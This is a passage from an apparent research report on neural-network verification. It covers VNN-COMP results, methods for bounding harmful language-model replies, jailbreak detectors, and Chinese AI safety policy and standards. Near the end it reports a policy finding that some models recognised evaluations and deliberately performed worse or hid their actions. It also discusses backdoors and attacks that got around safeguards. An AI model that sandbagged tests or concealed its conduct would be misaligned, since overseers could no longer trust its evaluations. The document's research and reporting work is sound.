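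### How VNN-COMP works

Each problem, or "instance", consists of a trained network, a property and a time limit. A tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. It gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it runs out of time or answers "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are correct.

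Related instances form a benchmark, and the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. If the best tool solves 50 instances and another solves 40, the second tool scores 80. One wrong answer would reduce the second tool's points from 400 to 250 and its score to 50. A tool's total is the sum of its benchmark scores, so it gains by handling as many benchmarks as possible.

The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The rules became stricter in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count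 against a tool that claimed a proof.

Some benchmarks have known answers, so any wrong answer exposes a bug in the verifier. One consists of 100 networks that encode 3SAT problems, half of which have a solution. The encoding is the kind used to prove that verification is NP-complete.

### α,β-CROWN and vibecheck

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021. (The first, in 2020, had no official winner.) Its core method is close to the one that the ISCAS researchers use. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe the original CROWN method as mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly, on which DeepSRGR builds.

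The improvements since then are easiest to see in the earlier example of an uncertain neuron:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The true minimum of y is 0. For the first neuron, DeepPoly chooses between the lower lines z and 0, where z is the neuron's input. These give limits of −4/3 and −1 on the output. α-CROWN can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and adjusts α to improve the final limit. Here the limit is

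−2/3 − |α − 1/3|,

so the best choice is α = 1/3, which gives −2/3. This equals the result of linear programming over the full triangles, but a graphics processor can calculate it much faster.

If the limit is still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases by fixing an uncertain neuron as on or off, a technique called branch and bound. When the second neuron is off, y equals the first neuron's output, which is never negative. When the second neuron is on, x₁ is at least x₂, so the first neuron must be on too and y = 2x₂. Both cases give the exact minimum of 0. β-CROWN includes the conditions from each split when it calculates the limits, so it does not need a separate linear program for every case.

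Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. The table shows selected results from the regular track, which had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks and a maximum score of 2,400.

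| Place | Tool | Institution | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Paris-Saclay University and CEA-List | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
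| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, which Bak first entered in the competition in 2020. Their new tool scored more than four times as much as nnenum, partly because nnenum covered about half as many benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor. Bak also helps organise the competition and has years of experience with verification. The result therefore shows how quickly experts can now build a leading verifier with AI, but it does not show that newcomers could do the same.

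### China's part in the competition

Almost no institutions in China appear in the lists of entrants to VNN-COMP. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 tools that took part between 2020 and 2022, none from an organisation in mainland China or Hong Kong. None of the eight tools in 2024, the seven in 2025 or the 13 in 2026 came from one either. The exception is 2023, when Zhong worked on α,β-CROWN while at Sun Yat-sen University.

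Another exception is the benchmark *cersyve*, which Yang and Shengbo Eben Li at Tsinghua proposed with three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. It was one of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. Among the benchmarks whose proposers Ladner and colleagues describe, it is the only one for which they name an institution in China.

*cersyve* concerns the control of machines rather than image recognition. A "safety certificate" is a network that marks out a set of safe states, such as combinations of position and speed. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system from a state inside the set to one outside it. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. Unlike a local robustness proof, this proof covers the whole range of possible states, which is feasible because each state consists of only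 two to six numbers.

Chinese methods also reach the competition through other teams' work. ACT, an entry from the University of New South Wales, draws on "eager falsification", the technique from East China Normal University and ShanghaiTech that checks the most likely wrong answers first. A sentence-classification benchmark builds on a review of earlier work on language that includes Cert-RNN, a method from the Zhejiang University researchers who surveyed certification.

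In 2025, the ISCAS researchers compared DeepInc with α,β-CROWN, the competition's leading tool, but did not enter the competition themselves.

### Why Chinese groups rarely enter

The absence does not show that Chinese verification research is poor. The ranking rewards tools that handle many kinds of network, which is only one measure of quality. For example, FastBATLLNN, which is very fast for one special type of network, came ninth of 11 in 2022 because it could compete on only one benchmark.

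**Different problems.** Some evidence supports this explanation. Many of the Chinese methods do work that the competition does not score. BDD4BNN counts adversarial examples, VeRe repairs networks, and the distance networks from Peking University must be trained from scratch. DeepInc is most useful when a network changes slightly, but the competition treats each instance separately.

But the explanation does not cover every tool. DeepSRGR and PRODeep address the same task as the competition's entrants. Even DeepPAC's statistical approach would not exclude it from the competition. SobolBox, an entry from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, also relies on sampling, and its developer describes its claims of proof as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox came 12th in 2026 with only two wrong answers.

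A competitive tool has to read standard file formats and support many types of layer. Brix and colleagues suggest that this work may discourage new teams. Teams registered 15 tools and submitted 13 in 2021, then registered 18 and submitted 11 in 2022. This is evidence that the effort deters teams in general, but not that it deters Chinese teams more than others.

Small teams can still take part. One person at RWTH Aachen entered SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack and then applies an existing bound-propagation library. It came ninth of 13. Another 2026 entrant had no institutional affiliation. A Chinese group with a working verifier could probably have entered, though it might not have done well.

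The direct computing costs are low. The time limits for all the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so a complete run would cost at most about 440 dollars at the roughly three dollars an hour that Müller and colleagues reported for most machines in 2022. The organisers also pay for the evaluation. A laboratory at ETH Zurich covered the teams' test runs in 2022, and two companies funded the computing in 2026. The organisers have since released their evaluation software so that teams can test their tools on their own servers.

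**Travel and export limits.** Travel is unlikely to explain the limited Chinese participation in VNN-COMP, because the competition's website for an edition before 2023 states that teams take part remotely and need not attend the workshop. Sun Yat-sen and Tsinghua have contributed, so there has been no general ban on Chinese institutions. Some tools need commercial software from American companies, such as the Gurobi solver or MATLAB, but others need no outside licence. Several organisers acknowledge research funding from the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency. This could make some Chinese institutions reluctant to take part, or American teams reluctant to include them, but there is no direct evidence that it has.

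**Career incentives.** The CCF's ranking of conferences gives Chinese researchers a reason to put a new method in a class A paper rather than spend months adapting a tool to other people's benchmarks. This fits the record of many Chinese papers and few competition entries. But researchers in Europe and the United States also need publications, and some of them enter every year. The short papers that SAIV introduced in 2025 offer some academic credit for taking part, but no Chinese team has entered a tool in either of the two competitions since then.

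The Chinese groups are probably absent from the competition partly because they work on different problems, and career incentives may explain more of their absence. The obvious way to find out would be to interview the groups, particularly those whose verifiers already suit the competition.

### American co-authors since 2024

Several of the earlier Chinese papers, including MACER, PACE and Ma Lei's 2018 testing papers, had partners in the United States. Among the more recent papers on verification and repair, VeRe, DeepInc and the 2025 papers on repair by patches and by preimage synthesis had no American partner.

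This is weak evidence of a decline. The earlier papers with American partners were about testing and training, whereas ISCAS was already working with British universities on verification in 2019. The difference may therefore reflect which groups wrote the papers rather than a change in any group's partners. Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon also collaborated recently on *cersyve*. Determining whether co-authorship with the United States has fallen would require a count of the field's papers by institution and year, which the main surveys do not provide.

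## Moving from small classifiers to language models and agents

Most of the methods described so far analyse networks that choose one label for an input. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2023, several groups that worked on verification and testing have turned to these models, and some also study agents, which are language models that can run commands or use other software. The old methods are hard to reuse because language models are much larger than the networks verifiers can handle, and because there is no agreed formula for a good answer.

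### The gap in size

The VNN-COMP 2026 competition gives a good idea of what verifiers can attempt. Language models are transformers, networks that relate each token to the others. The competition's "vit" benchmark contains two transformers that classify images. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters (values set during training), and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's proposers kept the networks small because transformers are hard to verify. A tool has 100 seconds per image to decide whether changes of up to one brightness level can alter the classification.

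The largest image classifier in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. This figure makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because the benchmark includes only 18 verification problems for the network, and the easiest allow just one pixel to change.

Meta's LLaMA language models, released for download in 2023, range from 6.7 to 65.2 billion parameters, according to *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The largest has about 470 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and about 900,000 times as many as the "vit" networks. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern language models have grown to hundreds of billions of parameters.

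A language model also runs once for every token it generates. Song and colleagues calculate that a LLaMA model with about 7 billion parameters produces 131,072 internal values per token, 4,096 in each of its 32 blocks. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens.

### No formula for a good answer

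Local robustness requires a model to give the same answer for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. Both "small distance" and "same answer" are hard to define for text.

A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but text changes by whole letters or words. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made the classifier treat two different questions as equivalent. Other small edits should change the answer, such as adding "not" to a question, which reverses its meaning.

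One solution is to list the allowed replacements for each word. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used interval bounds to cover all these versions at once for text classifiers. DeepT uses zonotopes to do this for transformers.

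Another solution is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how robustly language models classify text. Embeddings can change by any amount, so ε is meaningful again. But most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word, so a failure found there may come from an input that nobody could type.

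The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much such a proof can leave out. One of its two datasets is about whether people are asking a chatbot if it is human, and the other about medical safety. An existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. Each box encloses the points for several reworded or misspelled versions of a sentence. The verifier has to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the embeddings, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

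Requiring the same answer is a problem for language models because they usually choose each token at random, according to calculated probabilities, so the same prompt can produce two different but acceptable replies. It is more useful to require that unacceptable replies be rare, but someone then has to define "unacceptable".

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) leave the definition of harm to an "oracle" that labels text as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and any guarantee depends on its labels. The researchers also assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. That is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but less so for a reply that quotes a false medical claim to correct it.

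Honesty is harder to specify than harmlessness. An oracle could compare a reply with known facts, but a false statement may be an honest mistake. Identifying a lie also requires knowing what information the model had, which the reply does not show.

Some rules for agents are easier to state precisely, such as "Never delete a file outside this folder." An ordinary program can check each command against such a rule before the command runs. The rule does not cover harm an agent could do with permitted commands, such as sending a misleading email.

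### The 2023 agenda and what followed

Xiaowei Huang's group in Liverpool led the 2023 survey, and one of its 17 authors was also affiliated with Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. The survey was an early attempt to plan how to apply verification and testing to language models. Huang and colleagues found that most research identified weaknesses in the models and noted a "conspicuous absence" of research on verifying the models.

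They argued that methods that analyse a network's parameters would not work well on models this large, and that researchers should concentrate on "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They proposed monitors that check a model while it runs, partly because verification takes so much computation and partly because users may ask for things unlike anything in the training data. They also suggested compressing models until verification became feasible.

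Later work only partly followed this plan. Statistical certificates require little more than a model's outputs. But most of the Chinese testing research described below examines internal values, because recording them and reducing them to a few numbers takes much less computation than proving something about every possible input.

### Statistical and exact limits on harmful replies

*Lumos* (2025) gives an example of a property that a statistical certificate can address: the probability of a safe response to prompts from a given harm-eliciting distribution is at least 0.99. The tester draws prompts at random, counts the safe responses and calculates a range that contains the true probability with a stated confidence, usually with the Clopper–Pearson formula from 1934.

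Nazeri and colleagues, who work in Britain and Germany, apply the same formula to repeated replies to one prompt. If none of n replies is harmful, the probability of a harmful reply is at most

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

with confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence, 1,000 harmless replies give an upper limit of 0.53%, and 10,000 give 0.053%. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes about 5.3 million replies.

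Sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful reply until one appears. Nazeri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that adds up the probabilities of particular replies. Suppose a model writes a certain first token with probability 0.02, then a second with probability 0.1 and a third with probability 0.5. If the oracle classifies this three-token sequence as harmful, the probability of a harmful reply is at least 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001. Each further harmful beginning raises this bound if it does not overlap with those already counted.

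The search uses the model's internal values to guess which tokens are likely to lead to harm. Poor guesses make the resulting lower bound on harm less useful but never wrong, so the result is sound and does not depend on a confidence level. However, like a counterexample in ordinary verification, a lower bound on harm can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

A search can also give an exact upper limit on the probability of harm. If it finds complete harmless replies with a total probability of 0.7, the probability of harm is at most 0.3. This works best when a few replies account for most of the probability. Long replies usually have too many variants, so the limit may stay close to 1.

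*BEAVER* (2025) calculates exact bounds on the probability that a model's replies satisfy a property. On three safety tasks and five open-weight models, it certified more prompts as risky than a sampling method did, and with less computation.

All of these certificates apply either to one prompt or to the average over a chosen set of prompts. Like DeepPAC's guarantee for images, they therefore do not rule out that someone could find an input that makes the model fail by searching for one.

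### Modelling a language model's internal states

LUNA takes its approach from model checking, which examines a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. Lei Ma, who had led early testing research in Harbin, was one of its authors, but all of them were at institutions in Canada, Japan, Germany and the United States. It works as follows:

1. LUNA records the model's internal values for each token and compresses them to a few dimensions.
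2. It divides the compressed space into regions, and each region becomes an "abstract state".
3. It counts how often the model moves from one state to another. If 90 of 100 visits to state A lead to state B, that step has a probability of 0.9.
4. It gives each state a score for the quality under study, such as truthfulness.

A new reply may be abnormal if it passes through low-scoring states or takes improbable steps. LUNA also measures coverage by counting the states and steps in the test data that did not occur when it built its model. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on three language models and seven datasets, using more than 6,300 hours of processor time. The area under the curve (AUC) for detecting adversarial inputs reached 83%. AUC is the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary one.

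Sun Meng's group at Peking University had worked on coverage testing and verification of smaller networks before adapting this method to detect harmful prompts. Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) explain in *ReGA* that LUNA may need hundreds to millions of states because it tries to model everything a language model does. ReGA compares the model's internal values for safe and harmful examples and keeps only the 8 to 64 directions that best capture the variation among them. It then groups the values into states and calculates a safety score.

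ReGA reached an AUC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations. These figures are not directly comparable with LUNA's 83%, because recognising a harmful request is a different task from detecting changes to an ordinary text.

LUNA and ReGA use "abstraction" in a weaker sense than the ISCAS verifiers do. They build their states from observed examples, so a new prompt can produce behaviour that neither tool has modelled. They are useful as detectors but cannot prove that a model is safe.

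### Coverage testing for language models

The old coverage criteria were hard to apply to large language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a study by the Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The team ruled out DeepGauge's range-based criteria because finding every neuron's range on all the training data would take too long. Storing the internal values for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, and the team estimated that those queries were equivalent to 0.0002% of the training data. At that rate, the full set would need about 2.6 million terabytes.

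The simpler coverage criteria remained usable. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary queries and attempts to get around a model's safeguards activated clearly different neurons. A detector based on these differences classified queries correctly 93.61% of the time on average, and could do so as soon as the model produced its first token. Coverage was therefore useful for recognising a known kind of attack, which is easier than showing that a set of tests is thorough.

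Ren and colleagues tested the second claim more directly. Their team, which again included Ma, came from the University of Science and Technology of China, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, and universities in Macau, Japan and Canada. They could use range-based criteria, probably because they fine-tuned each model for a specific task with a much smaller dataset.

For classification tasks, the researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model got wrong or 5,000 similarly altered versions that it still got right. The original DeepGauge experiment lacked this comparison. Almost all of the increase in coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused errors. On LLaMA-2, adding the misclassified texts raised boundary coverage from 45% to between 62% and 68%, but across the study, misclassified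 texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than correctly classified ones did.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. It rose as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the tests were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 when they represented the categories more evenly. Using coverage to guide the search for new failures increased the number found by only 3.35% or 4.56% (the paper gives both figures). The study also supports the earlier criticism that adding tests can lower Neural Coverage (NLC), the criterion from Hong Kong. The basic version of NLC fell in all nine comparisons when the researchers added misclassified texts.

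Sun's group responded by changing what coverage measures. Attacks on image models exploit small changes in pixel values, so it makes sense to track neurons in general. Wei and colleagues argue that harmful replies depend on what a prompt means, and that most neurons are irrelevant to this. RACC therefore uses 100 harmful prompts to find 64 directions along which the model's internal values vary. Six criteria then measure how many of these directions, or combinations of them, a set of tests activates.

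The table shows average results for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers started with harmful prompts from the SorryBench dataset and added different kinds of prompts.

| Prompts added | Change in RACC coverage | Change in neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Rewordings of harmful prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
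| Prompts that got around the safeguards | +7.7% | +9.6% |

Neuron coverage rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, so it would mislead anyone using it to judge a safety test. RACC avoids this error, but its advantage in recognising successful attacks is smaller. Successful attacks raised RACC coverage by only about two percentage points more than other harmful prompts did.

The researchers decided in advance which prompts should raise coverage, then checked whether RACC coverage rose as expected, much as the Hong Kong team had done with NLC. The results do not show that a safety test with high RACC coverage will find most of a model's failures. RACC also depends on its 100 starting prompts, so it may miss a type of harm that they do not include.

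### From image attacks to multimodal models

Zhu Jun's group at Tsinghua, which published the momentum attack on image classifiers in 2018, has also moved to larger models. As late as 2023, its members were studying attacks on image classifiers and the robustness of vision systems for self-driving cars. In 2024, they presented MultiTrust, a benchmark for multimodal models, which process images as well as text. It tests more than 20 models on 32 tasks and covers more aspects of trustworthiness than the earlier work on robustness.

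In 2025, members of the group introduced STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after three rounds of training and with extra search when answering, scored 0.94 on StrongREJECT, a test of how well models resist harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, scored about the same.

Zhu's group has moved from finding failures in classifiers to measuring and reducing harmful behaviour in general-purpose models. Its experience with attacks is relevant to the new work, but neither MultiTrust nor STAIR provides a proof.

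### Proving the programs that models write

Another approach is to prove properties of a model's output. This suits programs, which have exact rules and can have exact specifications. A language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a separate proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.

Bollig's three-neuron network computes the larger of two numbers, and a short program can do the same: if a > b, return a; otherwise, return b. The specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The program meets all three conditions for every possible input. If a > b, it returns a. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a, and it returns b.

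The size of the language model doesn't matter here, because the checker never examines it. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can write a ten-line program, and the checker needs to verify only those ten lines and their proof.

The specification can still be wrong. If someone leaves out the third condition, a program that returns |a| + |b| also passes, since this sum is never smaller than a or b. For inputs of 2 and 3, it returns 5. The risk is greater if the same model writes both the program and the specification, because both may contain the same misreading of the task.

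Proving a program correct, even against the right specification, does not verify the model that wrote it. The proof does not cover the next program the model writes, or its answer to a medical question. For example, a proof that vibecheck's code is correct would make that verifier's results more reliable, but it would not show that Claude, which helped to write it, is honest or harmless. When an agent runs a program, the proof covers what the program does, but not the agent's decision to run it.

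Some research on model-written code does not aim at proof. Tsinghua University's Trustworthy AI & Software Lab studies how to defend AI models against attack and how to use AI to test and repair ordinary software. Its representative publications include LONGCODEU, a 2025 benchmark of how well language models understand long pieces of code. Such a benchmark can help a company choose a model for a large software project, but the company still has to check the code the model writes.

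### Which methods carried over

Statistical sampling carried over best to language models. It only requires running the model and judging its replies, so it works on models of any size if the tester can run them enough times. It still gives a weaker guarantee than a robustness proof, as it did for image classifiers.

Parts of certification also carried over. Huang and colleagues describe RanMASK, which adapts randomised smoothing to text classifiers by repeatedly hiding random words and taking a majority vote of the resulting predictions. For language models, Zhou and colleagues mention the erase-and-check defence, which removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the shortened versions.

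Erase-and-check offers a discrete counterpart to a certified radius. Suppose a filter detects a certain harmful request, and an attacker adds up to ten tokens to the end to disguise it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last one to ten tokens removed. One of these 11 versions is the original request, so the filter will catch it. This guarantee holds for every possible ending of up to ten tokens, but only for requests that the filter already detects. The extra checks also increase false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of texts at each of the 11 lengths, the defence could wrongly flag up to 11% of harmless prompts.

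Mainly the vocabulary of coverage testing and abstraction carried over to language models. The new tools still count states or divide up internal values, and some work well as detectors, but high coverage has not become strong evidence that a language model is safe. The abstract models no longer come with the guarantee that made abstraction useful for proof.

Exact methods such as BDD4BNN have mostly been applied to small networks, and ordinary language models lack the special design that Peking University's distance networks need. Bound propagation is a partial exception, because tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle the operations in a transformer. For now, its most practical use with language models may be to verify small components around them. The safeNLP proposal suggests using a verified classifier to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. Verification could guarantee how the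 classifier behaves on a stated set of inputs, but the larger model would still need testing.

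## Trustworthy AI in Chinese policy and technical standards

Verification and robustness testing could become routine in China if regulators or standards bodies asked developers to do them. Official documents discuss them mainly under the term "trustworthy AI", which has roots in Chinese formal methods research.

### How the term entered policy

Chinese formal methods researchers trace trustworthy AI to a 2017 proposal by He Jifeng. The term took on a wider and looser meaning in July 2021 with the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and JD Explore Academy, part of the online retailer JD.com. Its preface traces the idea to politics, quoting Xi Jinping's October 2018 call for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable, and citing the principles that the G20 governments adopted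 in June 2019. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) called the document China's first high-profile white paper on the subject and noted that no definition of trustworthy AI was widely agreed on.

The preface names three core concerns: stability, explainability and fairness. Stability is the closest of the three to robustness. But when Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the white paper, summarised its technical advice, it singled out two privacy methods, federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the calculation and S is any set of results, it requires that

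Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. This is a mathematical guarantee, like a robustness proof, but here ε limits the loss of privacy, not the distance between inputs. Developers obtain it by adding random noise during training, so they don't have to analyse the finished network, and network size is much less of an obstacle. CSET's summary presents both methods as protection against cyberattacks, but neither stops a network from misreading a slightly altered picture.

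The white paper also recommended new laws, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence. Insurance could create a use for some of the testing research, because insurers need to know how often a system will fail in service. The groups in Nanjing and Tianjin try to estimate this rate from a small number of labelled inputs. A proof about how a network handles small changes to one picture would help less in setting a premium.

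*大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), published in December by SenseTime, an AI company, and CAICT, a think tank, applied the idea of trustworthy AI to large models. Its preface lists risks including security flaws, privacy leaks, weakness against attack, bias and infringement of rights. SenseTime and CAICT interviewed developers and users for the report. They name Ant Group, Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu as the main contributors, and no formal methods group is among those named.

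### Three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has issued its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body, but the framework is only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, and that companies may follow to win customers' trust (interview carried by 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

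Robustness appears in all three versions:

- **Version 1.0.** TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes greater robustness among the aims of its technical measures. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the document as addressed mainly to the private sector.
- **Version 2.0.** This version kept the structure of the first but divided risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) lists bias, robustness and adversarial attacks among the technical risks it covers.
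- **Version 3.0.** Weak robustness is one of three risks of algorithms, beside poor explainability and bias. The drafters attribute it to the size and nonlinearity of deep networks, which changing conditions or deliberate interference can easily disturb.

The topics grouped with trustworthy AI also changed. Wen dates the framework's trustworthy AI principles to version 2.0, which added a single principle covering both trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control. China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Version 3.0 keeps the two topics together, but most of its new material is about AI agents. In Chinese, its appendix on managing the risks of agents is nine pages long, and its appendix on trustworthy AI is two.

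The risks in version 3.0 match much of the research from Chinese groups and their partners abroad, including work that has little to do with local robustness:

| Risk in version 3.0 | Related research | Main limit of that research |
|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness of deep networks | DeepSRGR and other bound-propagation tools | Proofs only for small networks, near chosen inputs |
| Robots misled by adversarial examples, blocked views or sudden changes of light | DeepHunter, which alters brightness and contrast and moves pixels | Finds failures but cannot rule them out |
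| Backdoors planted in a model | VeRe, which repairs the responsible neurons | Success measured on test inputs |
| Faults in AI development frameworks and libraries of operations | LEMON and DevMuT | Someone has to investigate each difference |
| Biased or discriminatory results | Provable fairness repair from Hangzhou | Needs a formal definition of fairness |

The entry on robustness does not specify how large an input change the network's answer must withstand, what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure either, so a company cannot use it to determine whether its own network is robust enough. TC260 grades risk by factors such as where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. These factors describe how much harm a failure could do, which a certified radius does not measure, so a regulator would need both.

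In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, Version 3.0 reports that some models, on recognising that they were being evaluated, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result. It concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is a reason to favour proof over testing, though Version 3.0 does not present it as one. Such behaviour would not undermine a sound proof, which covers every input in the stated set whether or not the model can tell that the input is a test, but no such proof is yet possible for models of this size.

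### Who is supposed to do the testing

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the officials who explained version 3.0, told CNR (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026) that evaluation would have three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties check the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Li also said that tests should follow real situations and change as the technology does.

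Wang Zhiwei, of the cyberspace regulator's data and technology centre, was more critical. He said that regular professional testing was still missing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Both men's employers helped to draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so this criticism comes from within a body that helped to write the policy. The gaps may give testing researchers an opening, since two of them, backdoors and safeguards, are close to subjects that Chinese groups already study.

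Translation can make the ties look closer than they are. The Chinese word for the third parties' task, *heyan* (核验), could reasonably be translated as "verification", but it means checking that something is as claimed. Formal verification has a different name, *xingshihua yanzheng* (形式化验证), and Li does not say the third parties' task requires a proof.

### Standards for assessing neural networks

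A framework can leave the details to technical standards, which specify what a laboratory should measure and how. The closest link between these standards and the verification community is a working group on trustworthiness, set up in August 2020 under TC28/SC42, the national subcommittee for AI standards. According to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, Xue Yunzhi of ISCAS, the institute that developed DeepSRGR and DeepPAC, leads the group. The three deputy leaders come from companies, including SenseTime.

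Because Xue has a post at ISCAS, the institute's verification researchers have a colleague in charge of the group most likely to use their methods. ISCAS is large, however, so this does not show that those researchers contributed.

SESEC lists two finished standards among the group's achievements, one from 2018 for assessing deep-learning algorithms and one from 2019 on quality and testing methods for machine learning. Both carry the prefix T/CESA, which marks them as standards of an industry association. Such standards are voluntary and rank below national ones. Provincial associations also issue them. In November 2025, for instance, the Sichuan cyberspace security association (四川省网络空间安全协会) published *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms*.

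The group was also working on seven other standards. One covers robustness requirements and evaluation methods for neural networks, and another covers privacy protection in machine learning. The rest cover risk management, a technical framework for trustworthy AI, ethics, dataset quality, and computing devices. Robustness and privacy therefore each have their own standard, while fairness has only a research report.

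The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have gone further towards naming methods in their 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in February 2026, when Britain's standards body, BSI, published *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

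The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 defines stability as a system's ability to keep its output the same when its input changes in specified ways. If the specified changes are all those up to a distance ε, this is local robustness. Stability was also the white paper's first core concern, but only as a general aspiration. A laboratory can check whether a system meets the draft's definition once the permitted changes are specified.

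The two parts also separate formal methods, such as bound propagation, from statistical methods, such as DeepPAC's sampling. A standard that accepts either kind of evidence without distinguishing between them would treat very different claims as equal.

China can take part in this work through TC28/SC42, the national counterpart of the ISO/IEC subcommittee that produces the series. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the government's plan for AI standards, covers international as well as domestic standard-setting. This does not show whether Chinese experts took part in Part 2 this way. BSI marks its version of Part 3 as identical to the ISO/IEC draft, but SESEC gives no such correspondence for the Chinese project on robustness, and a similar title is not enough to establish one.

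### How CAICT evaluates models

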